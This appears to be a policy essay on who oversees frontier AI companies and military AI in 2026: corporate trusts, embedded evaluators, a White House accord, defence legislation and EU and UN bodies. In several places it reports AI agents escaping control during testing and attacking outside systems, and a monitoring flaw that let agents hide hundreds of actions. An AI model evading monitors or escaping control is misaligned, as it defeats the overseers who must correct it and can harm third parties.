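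So far the effect has been mostly statements and proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Meta declined to comment. By early December Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, with a five-part plan for legislation, and OpenAI had proposed tracking progress by how well its models predict text (both described in Zvi's *AI #197*). The letter may have helped, but the Hugging Face attack gave the same people a separate reason to act. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the attack had made OpenAI pause its own training. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in November.

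### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Directors and outside evaluators can also restrain executives. The table compares the main arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Check | Who chooses its members | Whom it can remove | What it is publicly known to have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The directors it elects, who make up most of the board | Nothing |
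| OpenAI Foundation, with its safety committee | The Foundation's own board | The company's directors | Two models, both delayed |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody | Nothing |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It is also entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic says that directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or replace them with others who would.

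Anthropic's seven founders together hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*), so any four of them can decide a question that needs a simple majority. The public investors who have bought shares since November also have votes, but they can't change the result on such a question.

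This arrangement spreads power only within a small group. Amodei needs the support of three other founders to win a shareholder vote, but all seven founders have worked together for years, and one of them is his sister Daniela, the company's president. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule that would have required an independent committee. The trust's power, which is a safeguard against investors, has therefore also removed a check on executives.

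The trust may be easier to weaken than it looks. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay written before the company went public, notes that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards the majority, investors would need the founders' support to make such a change. The founders could then protect the trust by refusing, or help investors limit it.

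Anthropic's trust has not faced an open conflict with Amodei, so nobody knows whether it would win one. OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman directly, but it still lost its conflict with him in 2023. If Anthropic's staff backed Amodei as firmly as OpenAI's staff backed Altman, the trust would have the same problem, and it would also have to act through the directors it elects.

### OpenAI's Foundation

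OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that builds the models and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the reorganisation only after OpenAI made 20 concessions. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes or stop a release.

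Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on whether OpenAI has kept its promises, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. Kolter did not say what the committee was worried about, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or asked for a few more days of tests.

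The report's main concern is the Foundation's independence from the company. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such director within a year of the reorganisation, but had not named one after ten months. When the Foundation judges how the company's directors have behaved, its members are therefore mostly judging themselves. Shared membership works against Madison's advice to give each body a will of its own.

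The committee is made up of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over safety, but the people who run the tests may hold most of the real authority.

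The attorneys general can act if the Foundation doesn't. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

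Bonta relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the concessions from 2025. He wants fines of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two organisations, the fines would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count very differently, but Bonta's other requests matter more. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

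### Evaluators inside the company

A board that gets its information from executives needs another way to check that information. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company to examine how it monitors its own agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production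 safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, but it gave the evaluators no power to make OpenAI fix them.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will place a six-person team at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

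OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions, which improves on the summer's terms. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still widen them. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, limits their access and can decline to renew their contracts, so evaluators who want to come back have a reason not to push too hard.

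Evaluators also depend on staff who know where to look. In early October OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. It also mentioned "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

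OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, the firings may discourage others, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI controls access, so it has the same power over critics that the Atomic Energy Commission had over Oppenheimer.

### Executives in army uniform

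Some leaders of AI companies are also military officers. On 13 June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. They serve as part-time senior advisers in a unit called Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) gives the unit's purpose as bridging the gap between commercial and military technology. Three more executives joined in June 2026, and the Navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

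The main objection is that these officers advise a customer of their own companies. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reports that they will not withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon. An Army spokesman, Steve Warren, answered that they don't make purchasing decisions and that the Army has no interest in favouring a company. His answer deals only with formal authority, but an adviser who helps the Army decide what it needs can influence a purchase before anyone compares bids.

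There is no public evidence that any of the seven has steered a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Of these companies, only OpenAI had an executive in the detachment, so a company did not need a commissioned executive to win an agreement.

The companies' agreements with the Pentagon may give them more influence than having executives in uniform does. All four developers agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models, and the Pentagon could brief them on military missions and plans. A later amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with combat commands to help staff use its system. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of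 their own products.

The Army needs this expertise because it can't ask good questions about AI without people who understand it. The danger is that it gets the expertise from the people it should be questioning. The overlap could also weaken a company's resistance to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its limits on a model, an executive who was also a reserve officer would have obligations to both sides.

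### If the research needs fewer people

Staff's leverage over AI companies depends on the companies needing them, and the companies report that they are handing much of the work to AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

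These figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and impressive numbers help a company raise money. The figures also describe work done under human supervision. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

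The table gives a rough calculation of how much work would still get done during a walkout if AI carried on without the missing staff. Each row assumes a different share of work that AI could continue alone.

| Work AI could do alone | If 9% of staff leave | If 95% of staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 5% |
| 26% | 93% | 30% |
| 80% | 98% | 81% |

The 9% is the midpoint of Wang's guess about the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, and the 95% is the share of OpenAI's staff who signed the 2023 letter. If AI could do 80% of the work alone, most of the work would continue even if 95% of the staff walked out. Neither company has reached that point, because writing 80% of the code is not the same as doing 80% of the research, and the AI still needs supervisors.

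The calculation also assumes that each part of the work can continue without the others. If every project needs a person to choose its direction or approve its results, losing 95% of those people could stop nearly everything, however much code the AI writes. The few people who still do those tasks would then have the leverage. A small group can agree on a protest more easily than a large one, but executives can choose its members for loyalty and pay them enough to stay, so it might be more willing to reinstate a chief executive than to restrain one.

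The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories made a request to the government but didn't seek the lasting rights that Forethought wants employees to secure, such as the right to be consulted, to speak to evaluators or to stop a project. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired came closer to seeking such rights in their own letter, which urged the company to protect open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers. After firing them, OpenAI said that it agreed with their recommendations.

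## AI today: who sits on the oversight bodies and what they can compel

If AI companies come to need fewer of the employees who might object, outsiders will have to do more of the checking. In late 2026, the bodies with some part in this include Congress, the Super Intelligence Force, the auditors and board committees promised in the White House accord, a planning committee that Congress ordered the Pentagon to form, the European Union's AI Office and a United Nations scientific panel.

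| Body | Who appoints it | Who sits on it | What it may see | What it can compel | Military use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Senior federal officials | What agencies and companies choose to share | Nothing in its own right | Not on its reported list of topics |
| The accord's auditors and board committees | Each company | Outside auditors and company directors | What the company shows them | Nothing by law | Not among the accord's main concerns |
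| Congress | Voters | Elected politicians | Whatever its committees can obtain, including by subpoena | Testimony and documents, and new laws if the president agrees | Yes |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Members sit by virtue of their posts | Pentagon civilians and officers | The Pentagon's own plans and systems | Little, since it mainly writes policy and reports | Yes |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Commission staff | Developers' documents and models | Information, changes to a model, and fines | No, if the use is exclusively military |
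| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | 40 experts | Existing research | Nothing | No |

The power indices from the section on formal models are of little use here because, apart from Congress, these bodies mostly advise, investigate or coordinate. It matters more what they can find out and whether anyone has to heed them.

### A task force of officials with other jobs

Trump announced the Force on 4 October, five days after the companies signed the accord. The White House has released few details, so Hindustan Times relies on other press reports to describe the charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, and the three other leaders are vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, are members. Two former officials, David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, take part from outside the government. Nobody on the reported list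 comes from Congress, the courts or a union.

The Force has 120 days to send Trump a report, so it is due around 1 February 2027. Its reported topics include risks to banking, energy, transport, farming and water, as well as biological threats, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards to the government. Those disclosures could be very useful to other overseers if the government shared them.

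Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has the most conflicting roles of the four leaders. He oversees the Pentagon's AI office and holds one of the three posts that must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts. As a vice chair, he now also helps advise the president on the risks of a technology he buys and promotes. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Both men know the industry well, which helps them judge what companies tell them, but neither started out as a sceptic.

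No statute created the Force, so it can't summon witnesses or order a company to stop anything. Its task is to examine how the government could respond to AI incidents using existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. Those powers belong to the members' own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is a vice chair of the Force, can demand documents from companies, and the Pentagon can stop buying from them. Companies know this and have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they may answer the Force's questions even though it can't compel them to.

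A separate executive order of 2 June also gives the government up to 30 days with some new "covered" models before their developers let other trusted partners use them, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The National Security Agency runs the testing, which is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

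Since that agency is part of the Pentagon, the first outsiders to examine a new model may work for one of its main military users. OpenAI has suggested that a civilian office in the Commerce Department could do the testing instead. Even if both offices ran the same tests, the civilian one would have less reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability that is also useful for attacking an enemy's computers.

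### An accord that the companies police themselves

The accord is one page long. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from both.

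On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed dates for these steps. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December, according to CNA. Each is to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards they are to check are due. This might let them influence the standards or leave them with little to do.

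If a company misses a deadline, nobody can sue it for breaking the accord. The text allows only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. As a customer, the administration could still show its displeasure, but the accord doesn't limit what the administration might ask for in return for overlooking the missed deadline.

The signers also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Common standards would help if each company fears falling behind its competitors by being careful alone. But such meetings are suspect under competition law because suppliers who agree on safety tests could also agree on what they will sell to the Pentagon and at what price.

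The fourth layer works only if directors can resist pressure, and a recent episode at Nvidia, one of the signers, is not encouraging. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The directors may also have had business reasons, since Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value. Still, a board that reversed its position on its chief executive after pressure from the president might also do so on an audit.

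### Who picks the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays them. State laws could change this. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process to validate AI auditors.

Validation establishes who is competent to audit, but it does not by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list or dropping one who finds too much. The incentives resemble those in Feaver's inequality. Suppose a client is worth $10 million to an auditor over the next five years, and reporting a serious flaw raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Reporting the flaw then costs the auditor $4 million on average. If a state can strike off an auditor who hides a flaw, and the auditor's whole business is worth $50 million, hiding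 it becomes the worse choice once the chance of exposure passes 8%.

An auditor with only one large client has much less to lose from being struck off. In the example, if the whole business were worth $10 million, the chance of exposure would have to pass 40% to deter misconduct. A small new industry serving a handful of developers may be closer to this case. Having the state assign auditors would remove most of the problem, even if developers still paid. Cambridge did something similar with Biogen, which paid the city for inspections that the company did not control.

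Not all developers have resisted audits. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it backed annual independent audits and a requirement for effective shutdown controls, according to Broadband Breakfast. An audit can protect a developer as well as restrain it, because a good report can help show a customer or a court that the company was careful.

Federal politicians may decide whether state audits survive. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar new state duties on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Meanwhile the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps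 lead the Force, has proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replies that the commission has no authority to override state law.

None of this gives a state authority over the Pentagon. Illinois can ask whether a developer tests its models properly, but not what the armed forces do with them after delivery.

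### What the defence act already requires

Congress can regulate military uses of AI directly. It usually does so through the annual defence authorisation act, because that is one of the few bills that pass every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many promote its use, but *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) identifies several that concern oversight.

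A US law orders the Pentagon to create the AI Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a serving officer, are to co-chair it. Most of its other members are senior Pentagon officials. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and controlling advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Unlike the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, it has an officer as co-chair and no outside members.

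The committee also has no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it may hold three or four meetings before its report is due. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by 1 April, but at the end of June there was no public evidence that it had. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee in March. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained attention from even a few members of Congress could keep such a committee from becoming a formality.

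Another provision created a team to develop a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and purely experimental systems don't count. A tool that forty staff officers at one headquarters use to plan air strikes could therefore be exempt from the required assessment.

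The clearest duty concerns autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such a weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before use, each time from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries. The deputy secretary can waive this process for an urgent military need. Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon has to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

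The notices tell Congress about decisions that outsiders would rarely discover, but the Pentagon doesn't have to send another if a waiver lasts longer than expected. The deputy secretary who grants waivers and the vice chairman who approves weapons also co-lead the steering committee, so they are in charge of the policy for their own decisions.

### The defence bill for 2027

Both chambers have since drafted further rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by changing a directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), each system would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut it down, and records of how it selected targets. The draft would also set up a central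 record of failures and near misses. It would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets.

The records of target selection may be the most useful part for outside oversight. They are hard information in Aghion and Tirole's terms, since an inspector with the right clearance could compare them with a commander's account. The Senate Armed Services Committee would also have Congress's auditors study the Pentagon's nondisclosure agreements and whistleblower protections, which affect whether insiders report problems.

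But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, which leaves open one of the two questions on which Anthropic broke with the Pentagon. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure the systems work under realistic conditions. The administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to do the testing the draft requires.

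The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and to name the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending their use. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both drafts as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. That seems right, though the House draft would leave more for the Pentagon to decide.

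Neither set of rules was law in early December. On 14 July, a Senate motion to end debate on taking up its bill failed with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Negotiators then worked on a joint text, and the rules on autonomous weapons could still change or disappear before a final vote.

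The negotiators agreed to add three measures on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, as first introduced, would make the Commerce Department tell Congress about certain export licences 30 days before approving them, and Congress could stop a licence with a joint resolution, Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. A later version would instead permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, with no further vote needed.

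The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A memo of 3 December sets out steps to establish it by next October, although support for it in the defence bill looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command would give Congress one officer to question about autonomous weapons, but it would also create a group inside the armed forces whose budget and careers depend on the success of those weapons.

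### Congress after the elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so they are up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. They also lack the 60 senators needed to end debate on most bills. To rewrite the law on military AI, they need Republican votes and usually Trump's signature.

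The majority on a congressional committee can investigate by issuing subpoenas, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. In the short run, this could matter more than a new statute, since much of what is known about the Pentagon's AI agreements comes from lawsuits and leaks. The administration may resist, and a court fight over a subpoena could take months.

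Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He and another senator introduced the bill on which the committee based its rules for autonomous weapons. If the final defence act leaves those rules out, he will be well placed to propose them again for the following year's act.

Democrats disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both chambers. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a new panel to protect their own jurisdictions. There is still a good reason to hesitate, because critics accused the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of becoming an ally of the programme it oversaw. Van Hollen's version would avoid part of that problem because existing committees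 would keep working on near-term bills.

In November, House members from both parties also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess incidents quickly by drawing on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what those contacts are willing to tell it.

### The most international bodies leave armies alone

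The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers over developers than any American body described here. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its staff carry out the Commission's powers under the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Commission can demand documents from a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require changes or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

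Member governments have representatives on a separate board that advises on how to apply the act, but they do not appoint the Office's staff. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to dangerous models. The panel serves as a fire alarm in Feaver's sense, and the Office can act on its warnings.

But Article 2 of the act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. If a developer sells one model to both European banks and armies, the Office can still examine the model because of its civilian sales, and any flaw it finds could concern the army too. The Office can't ask what the army uses the system for, or whether a soldier checks its recommendations.

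The UN panel has the widest membership and the least power. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or organisation. They assess existing research and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters.

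Both exclusions have understandable reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and governments were more likely to agree on a UN panel that would not study their weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in separate talks under a treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so each participating state in effect has a veto.

The exclusions also prevent European inspectors from filling gaps in American oversight. Of the bodies in the table, only Congress is independent of the president and has power over how the American military uses AI. The others either answer to him or deal with developers and civilian uses.

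### The case for a small executive body, and the case against it

A body like the Force can act quickly. Trump set it up within a week of the accord, and its report is due within 120 days. The Pentagon's statutory team, by contrast, has more than two years from the passage of the 2026 act to assess the department's main AI systems. If AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a power company, officials would need to bring together intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and civilian regulators within hours. The Force's leaders already know one another and can call the president. A large commission with members from unions, universities and rival parties probably couldn't meet that quickly.

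Secrecy is another advantage, since details of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But a small body with good security could also protect those details from outside the executive. Congressional committees receive classified briefings, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nuclear secrets.

Supporters can also argue that having one leader makes it clear whom to blame. When several agencies share a job, each can blame the others and, under Aghion and Tirole's model, may also investigate less. Clayton is the Force's named leader, and Congress can question him about it. This argument is only partly convincing, because Clayton only recommends decisions and can't be accountable for what the president and the agencies decide. The Senate also confirmed him to run the intelligence services, not to oversee AI companies.

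The main argument against such a body is that it cannot check the president who appoints it and receives its report. If he ordered an unlawful use of military AI, a member who objected could refuse to help or resign, but the Force has no power to block the order.

Trump also told the Force to ensure that America keeps its lead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". That aim may be sensible, but the same people must now judge whether a model is too dangerous to release or use. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because of a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

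A body without a statute lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it. Trahan complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, and another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Congress could pass a law that still lets a small executive group quickly order an emergency halt or approve an urgent use, but requires the group to explain itself afterward to people the president can't dismiss.

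The deputy secretary of defense can issue an autonomous-weapon waiver at once but must tell Congress within 30 days, and the waiver continues if Congress does nothing. If each waiver instead expired after 90 days unless Congress renewed it, the Pentagon could still act quickly but would no longer benefit from delay. However, a divided Congress could then let the waiver for a useful weapon lapse in the middle of a war.
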